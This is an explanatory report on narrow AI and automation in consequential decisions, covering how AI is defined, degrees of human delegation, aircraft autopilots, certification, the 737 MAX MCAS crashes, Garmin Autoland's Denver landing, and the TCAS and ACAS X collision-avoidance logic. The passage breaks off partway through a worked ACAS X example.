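# Narrow AI in Consequential Decisions, from Autopilots to Weapons and Policy, and Its Expansion toward General Capability

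## What narrow AI is and how decisions are handed to it

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as holding an aircraft on its approach path, timing traffic lights, ranking job applications or choosing the next video. Axios' *Inside the quiet AI revolution* (2018) listed spam filters, machine translation, web search and film recommendations as examples already in everyday use. General capability, by contrast, is competence across many unrelated tasks, including tasks nobody specifically built the system to do.

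Engineers can write a narrow system's rules by hand, or they can use machine learning, which sets a program's behaviour by fitting it to data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the idea with a spam filter. People mark old emails as spam or not spam, the program adjusts itself to fit those marks, and it then sorts new mail by the patterns it found. In reinforcement learning, another branch of machine learning, the program tries actions and shifts towards those that produce a higher numerical reward. A system's objective is the quantity its makers want to maximise or minimise, such as the reward or the number of sorting errors.

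A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks with little or no retraining. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, are the most familiar example. A general-purpose model can still be given a narrow task. For example, a bank can use one only to read payslips.

### Whether a hand-written autopilot counts as AI

A traditional autopilot compares the aircraft's actual path with the one the pilot selected and moves the controls using formulas that engineers chose. Authorities disagree on whether this counts as AI, and sometimes a single authority gives conflicting answers.

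The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats AI as one form of automation among others. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies the autopilot as "control automation". Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI components from other automation because they are "learned, rather than designed". This matters in practice because engineers can trace each low-level requirement in ordinary avionics to a requirement of the whole aircraft and explain why it is there, but they cannot trace a neural network's weights, which may number in the thousands, to anything in the specification. A hand-written autopilot is not AI by this test. It arguably is AI under the much wider definition at the start of the same roadmap, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

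The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. Under that definition, which is close to the one used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's guidelines exclude software that runs on rules set solely by people, but include expert systems, which apply rules and facts that specialists wrote down. The definition therefore covers an early medical expert system but not a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula. Elsewhere the guidelines mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ.

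A legal commentary on the draft guidelines, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), said the examples lacked "an obvious underlying logic". That criticism also applies to the final text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

Software can also lose the label "AI" as it becomes familiar. When software improves or speeds up established optimisation methods, the Commission treats many years of settled use as a sign that it does only basic data processing and so is not AI. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, described the same habit to Axios: "We don't call them AI because they're already here." This makes the label a poor guide to how many decisions people have handed over. Passengers depend on an automatic landing whether its rules came from an engineer or from data. This report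 therefore uses "narrow AI" to cover hand-written rules as well as machine learning. The origin of the rules still affects how anyone can check a system before relying on it.

### Counting tasks or counting interventions

Narrow AI is usually defined by the number of tasks a system can do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) called a system narrow if its makers created it for "a unique task or class of tasks", and broadly capable if a single algorithm can perform a wide variety of tasks. The weakness of this definition is the word "class", since someone who treats everything done in text as one class will call a language model narrow.

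Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, rejects that argument. A language model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code, and treating all of this as one domain stretches the idea of a domain "to the point of vacuity". Text is a medium that lawyers, programmers and doctors all work in. But Kriuk does not want to call the model general either, and proposes a definition that does not depend on counting tasks. A system is narrow if a person has to change its behaviour from outside whenever new circumstances require it to behave differently. Narrowness then comes in degrees, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten.

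The two definitions can rank the same systems in opposite order. Kriuk's example of a specialist is a program that solves one family of physics equations and picks its own step size and grid, so nobody has to tune it. A language model does hundreds of jobs, but when the setting changes, somebody has to rewrite its instructions, retrain it or change which documents it can look up. The equation solver is therefore narrower than the language model when measured by the number of tasks it does, but broader when measured by how often people have to intervene.

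Kriuk also offers a formula, the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the expected number of settings that people must choose to apply the system to a task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of that specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings and the new system needs 5 while performing 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

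The formula does not quite match the definition, which concerns repairs after circumstances change. Its h term counts choices made at deployment, so a system could score well at launch and then need weekly attention. Kriuk concedes that the measure is crude and that developers could game it by hiding settings in fixed constants. Treating every prompt as an outside intervention is also a problem, because a new employee who needs instructions would then count as narrow too. The monograph, which Kriuk published independently, proposes a definition but reports no new experiments or measurements of real systems.

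Despite these objections, it is right that much of the work that keeps a system running is invisible from outside. For example, an engineer may notice that incoming data have shifted, adjust the preprocessing, retrain the model and redeploy it. Counting the tasks a system performs leaves this work out. Like Kriuk, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a panel report from a long-running study of the field, treats adaptation as important. It lists the ability to keep learning across many domains, without extensive retraining for each, among the key capabilities for more general AI. It is sensible to keep defining narrow AI by task count and to ask separately, for each system, who steps in when conditions change.

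Neither count shows how much work machines might take over. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their survey respondents about narrow systems that would together do most of the tasks people are paid for. They linked this scenario to Eric Drexler's proposal of AI as a set of services. People could hand many decisions to machines even if no single machine were general.

### From input to effect

Suppose a plumber asks a bank for a 10,000-euro loan to replace a van. AI is used in loan approvals, which AI100 lists among the applications that affect people's lives in a critical and personal way.

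The bank gives its software the plumber's income, existing debts and past payments as input. From these the software computes a prediction, here a 12% chance that the plumber will fail to repay. To turn the prediction into a decision, the bank needs a rule, which depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose it earns 1,200 euros if the plumber repays and loses 6,000 on average if not. The expected result of lending is 0.88 × 1,200 − 0.12 × 6,000, a gain of 336 euros. The break-even point is a default risk of 1,200 / 7,200, or about 17%, so a bank that cares only about expected profit lends. A more cautious bank with a cut-off of 10% refuses, given the same prediction. The effect is what happens in the world afterwards, such as the plumber buying the van with the loan or looking elsewhere after a refusal.

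People can go wrong at each step, and getting one step right does not prevent errors at the next. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objective, which is internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider had in mind. The loan model's objective might be to match past repayment records, while the bank's purpose is sound and lawful lending. Those records cover only people the bank lent to, so a model can fit them closely and still misjudge the kind of applicant the bank used to turn away.

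### Four degrees of delegation

The same software, with the same 12%, can hold very different amounts of power over the plumber.

When the software gives advice, a loan officer sees the 12% beside the rest of the file and makes the decision. She may weigh it heavily or ignore it, and if the software is down she can still do her job.

Human approval hands more of the decision to the software, which applies the bank's cut-off and prepares an offer. The bank sends the offer only if the officer approves it. She now starts from a finished decision, and disagreeing with it takes more effort than agreeing.

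With human supervision, the system sends the offer without waiting for the officer's approval. She watches a list of the day's loans and can stop any of them before the bank transfers the money that evening. If she does nothing because she is busy or at lunch, the plumber still gets the loan, whereas before it would not have gone through without her approval.

At the last degree, the software acts without anyone reviewing individual decisions. The money moves within minutes, and the bank looks only at monthly totals. If the software had wrongly refused the plumber, no one at the bank might have known about the case until the plumber complained.

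Systems used for advice or approval are advisory, meaning their output takes effect only if a person adopts it. Systems that work under supervision or unwatched are acting systems, meaning their output takes effect without a person approving each decision. An advisory system can easily become an acting one by accident. The European Commission gives the example of software that recommends a candidate to hire, whose recommendations become decisions if an employer applies them automatically. Approval can also become a formality even when the written procedure stays the same. An officer with twenty seconds per file will mostly approve, and even without time pressure people show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

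Scales of delegation are an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment, through the levels of driving automation set by the engineering body SAE, to recent scales for AI. The scales differ in where they divide one level from the next.

The FAA has four categories for an automated flying task. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot who does the task. "Supervised" automation does the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to take over. "Alternative" automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task in the rest. "Autonomous" automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task. The FAA has no separate category for automation that needs a person's approval before it acts, which would make little sense for a control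 correction that cannot wait. It instead divides unmonitored automation into two categories, depending on whether a person could still do the task. The same question arises at a bank once nobody on the staff remembers how to assess an application by hand.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Each level is named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the approver level, the agent contacts the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step or needs permission. One system can thus have two degrees of autonomy at once. For example, a bank might require human approval for large loans but not for small ones. The paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals".

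The FAA holds that as automation takes over work people used to do, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer, and never to the AI itself.

### How a system's role grows

A bank can enlarge its loan software's role by taking a model built on salaried borrowers in one city and using it for self-employed people across the country. The task and the loan officer's powers stay the same, but the operating conditions widen. These are the places, inputs and situations for which the makers designed and tested the system. The FAA warns that a system may perform worse outside the conditions its developer first considered. The agency plans to expand the use of AI in aviation in a controlled way, gaining experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before scheduled passenger flights.

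A narrow AI system can become hard to manage as it takes on more tasks, even if each addition is sound. For example, software that once estimated default risk may now also set the interest rate and chase late payments. In aircraft, the FAA notes that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict how the whole system will behave in time to intervene. That is partly why the FAA refers to automated tasks and avoids the phrase "autonomous aircraft", from which an engineer cannot tell what to require.

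An AI system's role can grow without new software when people lose their veto over its decisions. The bank can move from approval to supervision by changing a default setting, or a manager can cut the number of reviewers. This kind of growth is the easiest to miss because testing the model before and after would give identical results.

Finally, the bank may replace a special-purpose component with a general-purpose model. The old model took a dozen numbers, while the new one reads the whole file, including the plumber's covering letter, so the letter's wording might now affect the score. Components have been replaced before. The FAA reports that the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance replaced logic that designers had built around scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning, but those models were still special-purpose. A general-purpose model brings abilities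 that the job did not call for, which make further tasks easy to add.

Some published scales treat these changes as one. A scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, starts with a single automated task, moves to a range of tasks, and ends with all tasks "without oversight or control". The review also reports a suggestion by Morris and colleagues that autonomy rises with general capability. That may hold as a tendency, but systems often have one without the other. A spam filter discards mail unsupervised though it does only one task, and a language model that drafts memos for a minister has no authority despite its far wider range.

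Four established uses have the longest records for examining these changes: flying aircraft, managing air and road traffic, screening job applicants, and recommending content. They include both physical control and judgements about people, and they differ in how much of the decision is delegated. The two newer and broader roles are controlling weapons and making government policy. In both, the situations are harder to list in advance than those of a runway approach, and a mistaken decision can affect people who never chose to deal with the system.

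## Aircraft autopilots and emergency landing systems

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early autopilot, a gyroscopic stabiliser, in France in 1914. On a modern jet the autopilot flies most of the journey and can land in fog, while two pilots supervise and can disconnect it at any moment. Emergency landing systems, first certified in 2020, choose the airport and land with nobody at the controls.

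### How a jet autopilot holds its course

An autopilot relies on sensor readings. Small ports in the aircraft's skin measure the surrounding air pressure, which gives altitude, and forward-facing tubes measure the extra pressure from the aircraft's motion, which gives airspeed. Gyroscopes and accelerometers track pitch, bank and heading. Vanes on the nose align with the airflow to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

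A computer subtracts the measured value from the selected value to get an error, moves a control surface to reduce the error, and measures again, many times a second. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each movement changes the next measurement.

Suppose the pilot has selected 35,000 feet and sinking air pushes the jet down to 34,900. The numbers here are illustrative, but the structure is typical:

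1. The error is 100 feet. The first rule asks for a climb of 5 feet per minute for every foot of error, so the target is 500 feet per minute.
2. At 450 knots the jet covers about 45,600 feet per minute, so it needs a flight path about 0.6 degrees steeper. The second rule raises the target pitch by that amount.
3. The third rule moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, by half a degree for each degree of pitch error. That comes to 0.3 degrees, less a correction if the nose is already rising fast.

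The commanded climb rate decreases as the jet gains altitude, and at 34,950 feet the first rule sets it at only 250 feet per minute. If the aircraft followed its targets perfectly, the altitude error would be about 37 feet after 12 seconds and 5 feet after 36 seconds.

If the engineers had chosen 50 instead of 5 in the first rule, the same error would call for a climb of 5,000 feet per minute. Because a jet takes a moment to respond, it would shoot past 35,000 feet and have to come back down. The simple rule also can't fully correct for steadily sinking air. If the air drops at 100 feet per minute, the jet settles 20 feet low, where the rule commands just enough climb to cancel the sink. Designers therefore add a term that builds up for as long as an error persists. Heading control works in much the same way, with an error in degrees producing a bank.

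The flight management computer stores the route and the aircraft's performance data, works out its position, and calculates and supplies the target path and speed. The airline chooses the computer's objective by entering a "cost index", the ratio of the cost of time to the cost of fuel. A high index makes the jet fly faster and burn more fuel.

For an automatic landing in low visibility, the autopilot follows two radio beams from the ground, one marking the runway's centreline and the other a descent path of about three degrees. It steers to correct any deviation from either beam. A radio altimeter measures the aircraft's height by timing radio waves reflected from the ground. At roughly 50 feet, it triggers the flare, in which the nose rises and the engines throttle back to soften the touchdown. Standards for the lowest visibility, known as Category III, require double or triple redundancy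 in autopilots, radio altimeters and navigation equipment, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. They also require a suitably equipped airport.

A further layer of software keeps the aircraft within safe flight. On Airbus jets with electronic controls, the software prevents the pilot from exceeding the steepest safe angle of attack, even with the stick pulled fully back, as long as the sensors agree. Boeing's 777 leaves the final decision to the pilot, making the controls heavier near the limit but letting the pilot exceed it by pulling harder.

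On the airliners now in service, the control loops, the flight management computer, Category III landing and these protective limits contain no machine learning.

### Certifying against very rare failures

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classify failures of airliner systems by their consequences. A "catastrophic" failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft or kill many of those on board, must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about one in ten million for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones. The agencies also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

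Redundancy makes such targets reachable. If one computer fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent computers will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The computers are not independent if they share a power supply or a programming error, so manufacturers separate the wiring and power and sometimes use different processors and software in each channel.

Testing alone could never prove the billion-hour target, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead combine measured failure rates for hardware with an analysis of how faults spread. Software does not wear out, so the authorities look at how strictly the developer worked. For the most critical code, the developer has to trace every requirement into the program and back, and show by test that each condition in each branch can change the outcome.

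Learned components fit this scheme badly. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, for example, performs mostly the same multiplications for every picture, so a single image exercises nearly all of its code and the branch tests reveal almost nothing. Nor can anyone trace a particular weight to a requirement, the difficulty that the FAA's roadmap identified. Testers therefore have to rely on the network's results on test images. A million independent images without a mistake would support an error rate below about three in a million, but successive frames from one approach are far from independent. One remedy is to have conventional software check the network's answer against an independent source, such as satellite position, and reject anything implausible, but this works only where such a source exists.

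EASA has published more detailed plans than the FAA. Under its 2024 guidance, developers should define the operating conditions, show that the training data cover them, control the training process and test the trained model on separate data. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, which focused on systems that assist people or work alongside them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that developers freeze before certification from models that keep learning in service. Two standards bodies, SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, have been drafting a joint process for certifying learned components. At the end of 2025, neither EASA nor the FAA had a settled general route for approving a neural network whose failure could be catastrophic. The US Air Force has let learned software fly an experimental fighter, but under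 military test rules with safety pilots aboard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Engineers can read every rule in hand-written software and still approve the wrong rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after a conventional program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed their noses down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced lift that tended to raise the nose. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as the certification rules required. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack grew too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. An early design made small movements and also needed an acceleration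 signal before it acted. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, let it move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and removed the need for the acceleration signal.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If a pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, it stopped, waited five seconds and could then act again in full. A persistent false reading therefore produced repeated nose-down commands.

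On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The crew could see the trim wheel turning, but nothing identified MCAS as the cause, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. An alert for disagreement between the vanes worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

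The pilots could have used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor and then turned the trim wheel by hand. The day before, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to follow this procedure.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. Shortly after take-off, its left angle-of-attack vane showed about 75 degrees while the right showed about 15. The crew used the cut-off switches to disable electric trim, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The flight data show that electric trim then came back on, and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more.

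MCAS could rely on a single sensor partly because of how Boeing classified its failures. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category that did not by itself require a second sensor, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. That assumption held up poorly when pilots faced many simultaneous warnings, most of which pointed to other problems. Pilots were formally supervising MCAS, but nobody had told those in the first accident that it existed.

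The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. Boeing also made the disagreement alert standard, and the FAA required simulator training. These changes remove the particular chain of events behind both crashes, but do less about the general problem that a calculation of rare failures can rest on a guess about how people will react.

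### How Garmin Autoland picks a runway and lands

Ordinary autopilots keep following their last instructions when the crew cannot give new ones. In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six aboard. AVweb's *Hypoxia Likely Cause Of Deadly Cessna Citation Crash* describes a similar case from 2023, in which a business jet flew on autopilot for nearly two hours after its pilot stopped responding. The Air Current reports that the Stewart crash directly inspired Emergency Autoland. The avionics company Garmin built the system for small aircraft, many of which carry a single pilot.

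Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button, and the system can also start itself. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, published before the first certification, explained that if the pilot stops answering prompts, the system lowers the aircraft to denser air and prompts again, then takes over if there is still no reply. A loss of cabin pressure can trigger the same descent.

The system then has to find somewhere to land. It considers airports within 200 nautical miles that have a published satellite-guided approach, according to Franklin's *Emergency Autoland* (2021), an EASA article for pilots and controllers. Garmin's patent, *Emergency autoland system* by Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues (2020), sets out one way of choosing among them, though the certified software may differ in detail. The program first throws out places with no hard runway or no suitable approach.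 It then gives each remaining runway a merit between −1 and 1 on each of several attributes, such as length, weather and travel time, where 1 is ideal and a negative value is out of limits. It multiplies each merit M by a fixed weight K, adds the results and picks the runway with the highest total:

total merit = Σ (K × M)

With invented numbers, the choice between a nearby airport with a short runway and a more distant one with a long runway might look like this:

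| Attribute | Weight | Near, short runway | Far, long runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway length | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wind | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Travel time | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Control tower | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total merit** | | **5.3** | **7.3** |

The distant airport scores higher. For an aircraft that needs little runway, the manufacturer might cut the weight on runway length from 4 to 1, and the nearby airport would score higher, 4.7 to 4.6. Twin & Turbine reports that each aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. Piper, whose M600 turboprop was the first aircraft with the system, asked for 5,000 feet of runway and accepted 4,500 if there was nothing better. Garmin's test pilots judged the results by asking whether they would have made the same choice. The weights were adjusted by hand to reflect their judgement, not through machine learning.

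Next the program plots a route around terrain, obstacles and bad weather, and keeps checking it. If the weather at the chosen airport becomes too severe, it picks another, and if the aircraft arrives too high, it circles to lose height. After the final approach fix, where the last descent begins, the system cannot break off the landing and try again, as a human pilot would if a vehicle strayed onto the runway. Satellite guidance takes the aircraft down the approach, and a radio altimeter helps to time the flare. The system then brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

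While active, Autoland transmits an emergency code and broadcasts its intentions by synthetic voice, but it cannot follow a controller's instructions. Franklin also lists conditions in which it may not work at all, including mechanical trouble, empty fuel tanks and a passenger's feet on the pedals. A pilot who recovers can take back control by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

Garmin won approval for Autoland at a lower reliability standard than Category III. Phil Straub, who heads its aviation business, told The Air Current that a one-in-a-billion standard would have put the system out of reach for much of the small-aircraft market. The safety case was based on the assumption that the crew was already incapacitated, so the flight would probably end badly without help. Straub would not say which requirements the authorities had relaxed.

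Whether Autoland makes a flight safer depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that it lands safely 99 times in 100. It would probably save passengers whose pilot is unconscious, but a healthy crew that would land safely 9,999 times in 10,000 would make a failed landing a hundred times more likely by handing over control.

### The landing near Denver on 20 December 2025

The first real Autoland activation involved a healthy crew. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks, and they left the emergency descent and Autoland functions on after these engaged automatically.

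The synthetic voice reported "pilot incapacitation" to controllers and announced a landing in 19 minutes at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Autoland had not measured the pilots' health. It uses fixed wording, which Franklin had published four years earlier, and its position reports include that phrase even if the pilots are awake. One of the pilots made a few calls on the emergency frequency, but they could not change frequency without cancelling the landing. The tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. The aircraft landed safely, and emergency crews found nobody who needed treatment.

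In its statement, the operator cited cloud, mountains, icing and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. It also cited Autoland's "all-or-nothing" design, which meant the pilots could keep either every part of the system or none. It said the pilots had been ready to take over if anything went wrong. The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but US rules allow a captain to depart from any rule to the extent an emergency requires.

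Flight instructors have disagreed about the episode. In the King Air magazine column *He Says, She Says* by Casey and Casey, Joe Casey said it was not a "save" because he thought two conscious pilots would have managed without Autoland. He also worried about a culture in which pressing buttons replaces flying. Deanna Casey defended the crew's decision as one of several right ones, though she would probably have flown the aircraft herself. She expected future training to encourage conscious pilots to switch the system off, partly so that they could tell controllers what was happening. It is unclear from the operator's statement whether the crew weighed the options well or showed automation bias, and The Air Current noted that the pilots had not spoken publicly.

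An official report could help, but neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, appears to have released findings by mid-October 2026. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying that it was investigating. Despite the headline, the NTSB was still gathering information to decide whether the event qualified for an investigation. Garmin has said that it is learning from the event. Straub conceded that the company had designed Autoland to work with a crew that could do nothing, and The Air Current found that Garmin had thought less about what a conscious pilot would want, such as control of the radio.

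The Air Current argues that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. For instance, the flight manual does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing. The FAA's principle that responsibility moves to the designer as automation takes over is hard to apply here, because the designer had assumed that no pilot would be able to fly and the law held the pilot in command responsible throughout.

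### More than 2,500 aircraft and one activation

Autoland has spread quickly. Garmin's count of equipped aircraft passed 2,500 in October 2026, according to Walsh's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026). The total covers more than 15 models and includes nearly 250 retrofits. The system began on a single high-end turboprop and, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), reached piston aircraft in 2025 and a twin-engine jet in early 2026. Each model needs its own approval. From late 2025, Pilatus delivered PC-12 PRO turboprops with Autoland installed, but owners could not use it until the FAA and EASA certified it in September 2026, according to Ryan's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (2026).

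Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026) reports only one real-world activation across all these installations. It showed that the system's parts can work together in cloud and icing, after a genuine fault and among other traffic. It was a weaker test of airport selection, because the airport the system chose, Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, was already the flight's planned destination, according to AvBrief. It did not test the intended case, in which passengers are alone with an unconscious pilot.

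One success in one attempt is very weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% at that level would take 299 successes in a row. Garmin's testing provides much stronger evidence. By spring 2019, Garmin had made 800 test flights in the M600 and many more landings than that, some of them on a runway it had asked the airport to leave unploughed after a snowstorm. But test pilots chose those conditions and were ready to intervene.

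The fleet's flight hours provide little evidence of Autoland's reliability, because the system was on standby for nearly all of them. Joe Casey estimated that the fleet had flown roughly 250,000 hours by December 2025, assuming 150 hours per aircraft a year. On the same assumption, 2,500 aircraft fly 375,000 hours a year. Even at one activation per 250,000 hours, the fleet would need about 200 years to reach 299 activations. Evidence of reliability will have to come mainly from flight tests and failure analysis, and neither Garmin nor the FAA has said publicly what reliability the system had to meet.

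## Air traffic: collision avoidance and flight planning

Several layers of protection keep aircraft apart. Before take-off, planners spread out the traffic, for example by assigning eastbound flights to odd thousands of feet and westbound flights to even thousands. During flight, air traffic controllers follow each aircraft on radar and tell pilots when to turn, climb or descend. If somebody makes a mistake, an onboard collision avoidance system has about a minute to prevent a crash.

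Aviation uses narrow AI both to avoid collisions with one or two nearby aircraft and to plan traffic across whole regions hours or days ahead. Engineers have studied collision avoidance systems for decades. The FAA launched its planning software in September 2026 and has published only a few figures on how well it works.

### How TCAS chooses between climbing and descending

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Congress required it after airliners collided with light aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the altitude.

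Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the rules that TCAS then applies:

1. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. If both numbers are small, it warns the crew about the traffic. If they are smaller still, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to change or limit the aircraft's climb or descent.
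2. To choose a direction, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the one that leaves more vertical distance.
3. It then chooses the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. If the minimum is 400 feet and levelling off would not achieve it, TCAS might tell the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, but not at 2,500.

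When both aircraft have TCAS, one tells the other not to climb or not to descend, so that they move in opposite directions.

TCAS is an advisory system, because the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, but it leaves little time for judgement. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that advisories usually come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Standard procedure is for pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft separation instructions.

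In July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, after only one crew followed TCAS. The system had instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed a controller who had told them to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that TCAS could have prevented the crash by instructing the 757 to climb once the Tupolev failed to comply. Its rules did not allow that reversal, but a later version, TCAS 7.1, added a rule for such cases. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that researchers had found eight other European events of the same type within five years.

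Despite this weakness, simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both carry it and both crews follow its advice. Katz and colleagues report that passenger and cargo jets now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Radar and transponders also improved over that period, so the decline isn't all due to TCAS.

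False alarms are a bigger complaint. In more than four years of US monitoring, 51% of advisories came when aircraft were 500 feet apart vertically and their pilots were keeping separation by sight. This is normal and legal, but TCAS has no information about what the pilots can see or intend. Engineers have struggled to reduce such alerts because TCAS consists of many interacting if-then rules, and changing one can alter the collision risk in largely unrelated situations.

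### How ACAS X works backwards from a collision

The successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces most of these rules with a large table that lists a score for each possible advisory in every situation. The software picks the advisory with the best score. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a situation consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the climb rate of each, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft come close horizontally.

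To build the table, engineers supply a probability model of how aircraft move, including random accelerations by the other aircraft and varying delays before the pilot responds. They assign a very large penalty to a near-collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then fills in the table by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards one time step at a time.

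Let J_k(s) be the lowest expected cost from situation s with k steps left. The recursion is:

J_0(s) = C if s is a collision, and 0 otherwise

J_k(s) = min over a of [ c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J_{k−1}(s′) ]

Here C is the cost of a collision and c(a) is the cost of advisory a, which is zero when the system issues no advisory. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that advisory a leads from situation s to the next situation s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations.

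A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Divide the sky into horizontal bands, and suppose two aircraft collide if they are in the same band when no steps are left. The other aircraft flies level. Without an advisory, our aircraft stays in its band with probability 0.4 and drifts up or down one band with probability 0.3 each. If told to climb, it moves up one band with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1, because the pilot may be slow. Descending works the same way. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 10 for each step with an advisory.

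With one step left and both aircraft in the same band, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for giving no advisory and 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 for telling the pilot to climb, so the system should give the advisory. With two steps left, the system uses the penalties it has just calculated. In the same band, the expected penalty is now 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 for giving no advisory and 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 21 for telling the pilot to climb, so the system should wait.

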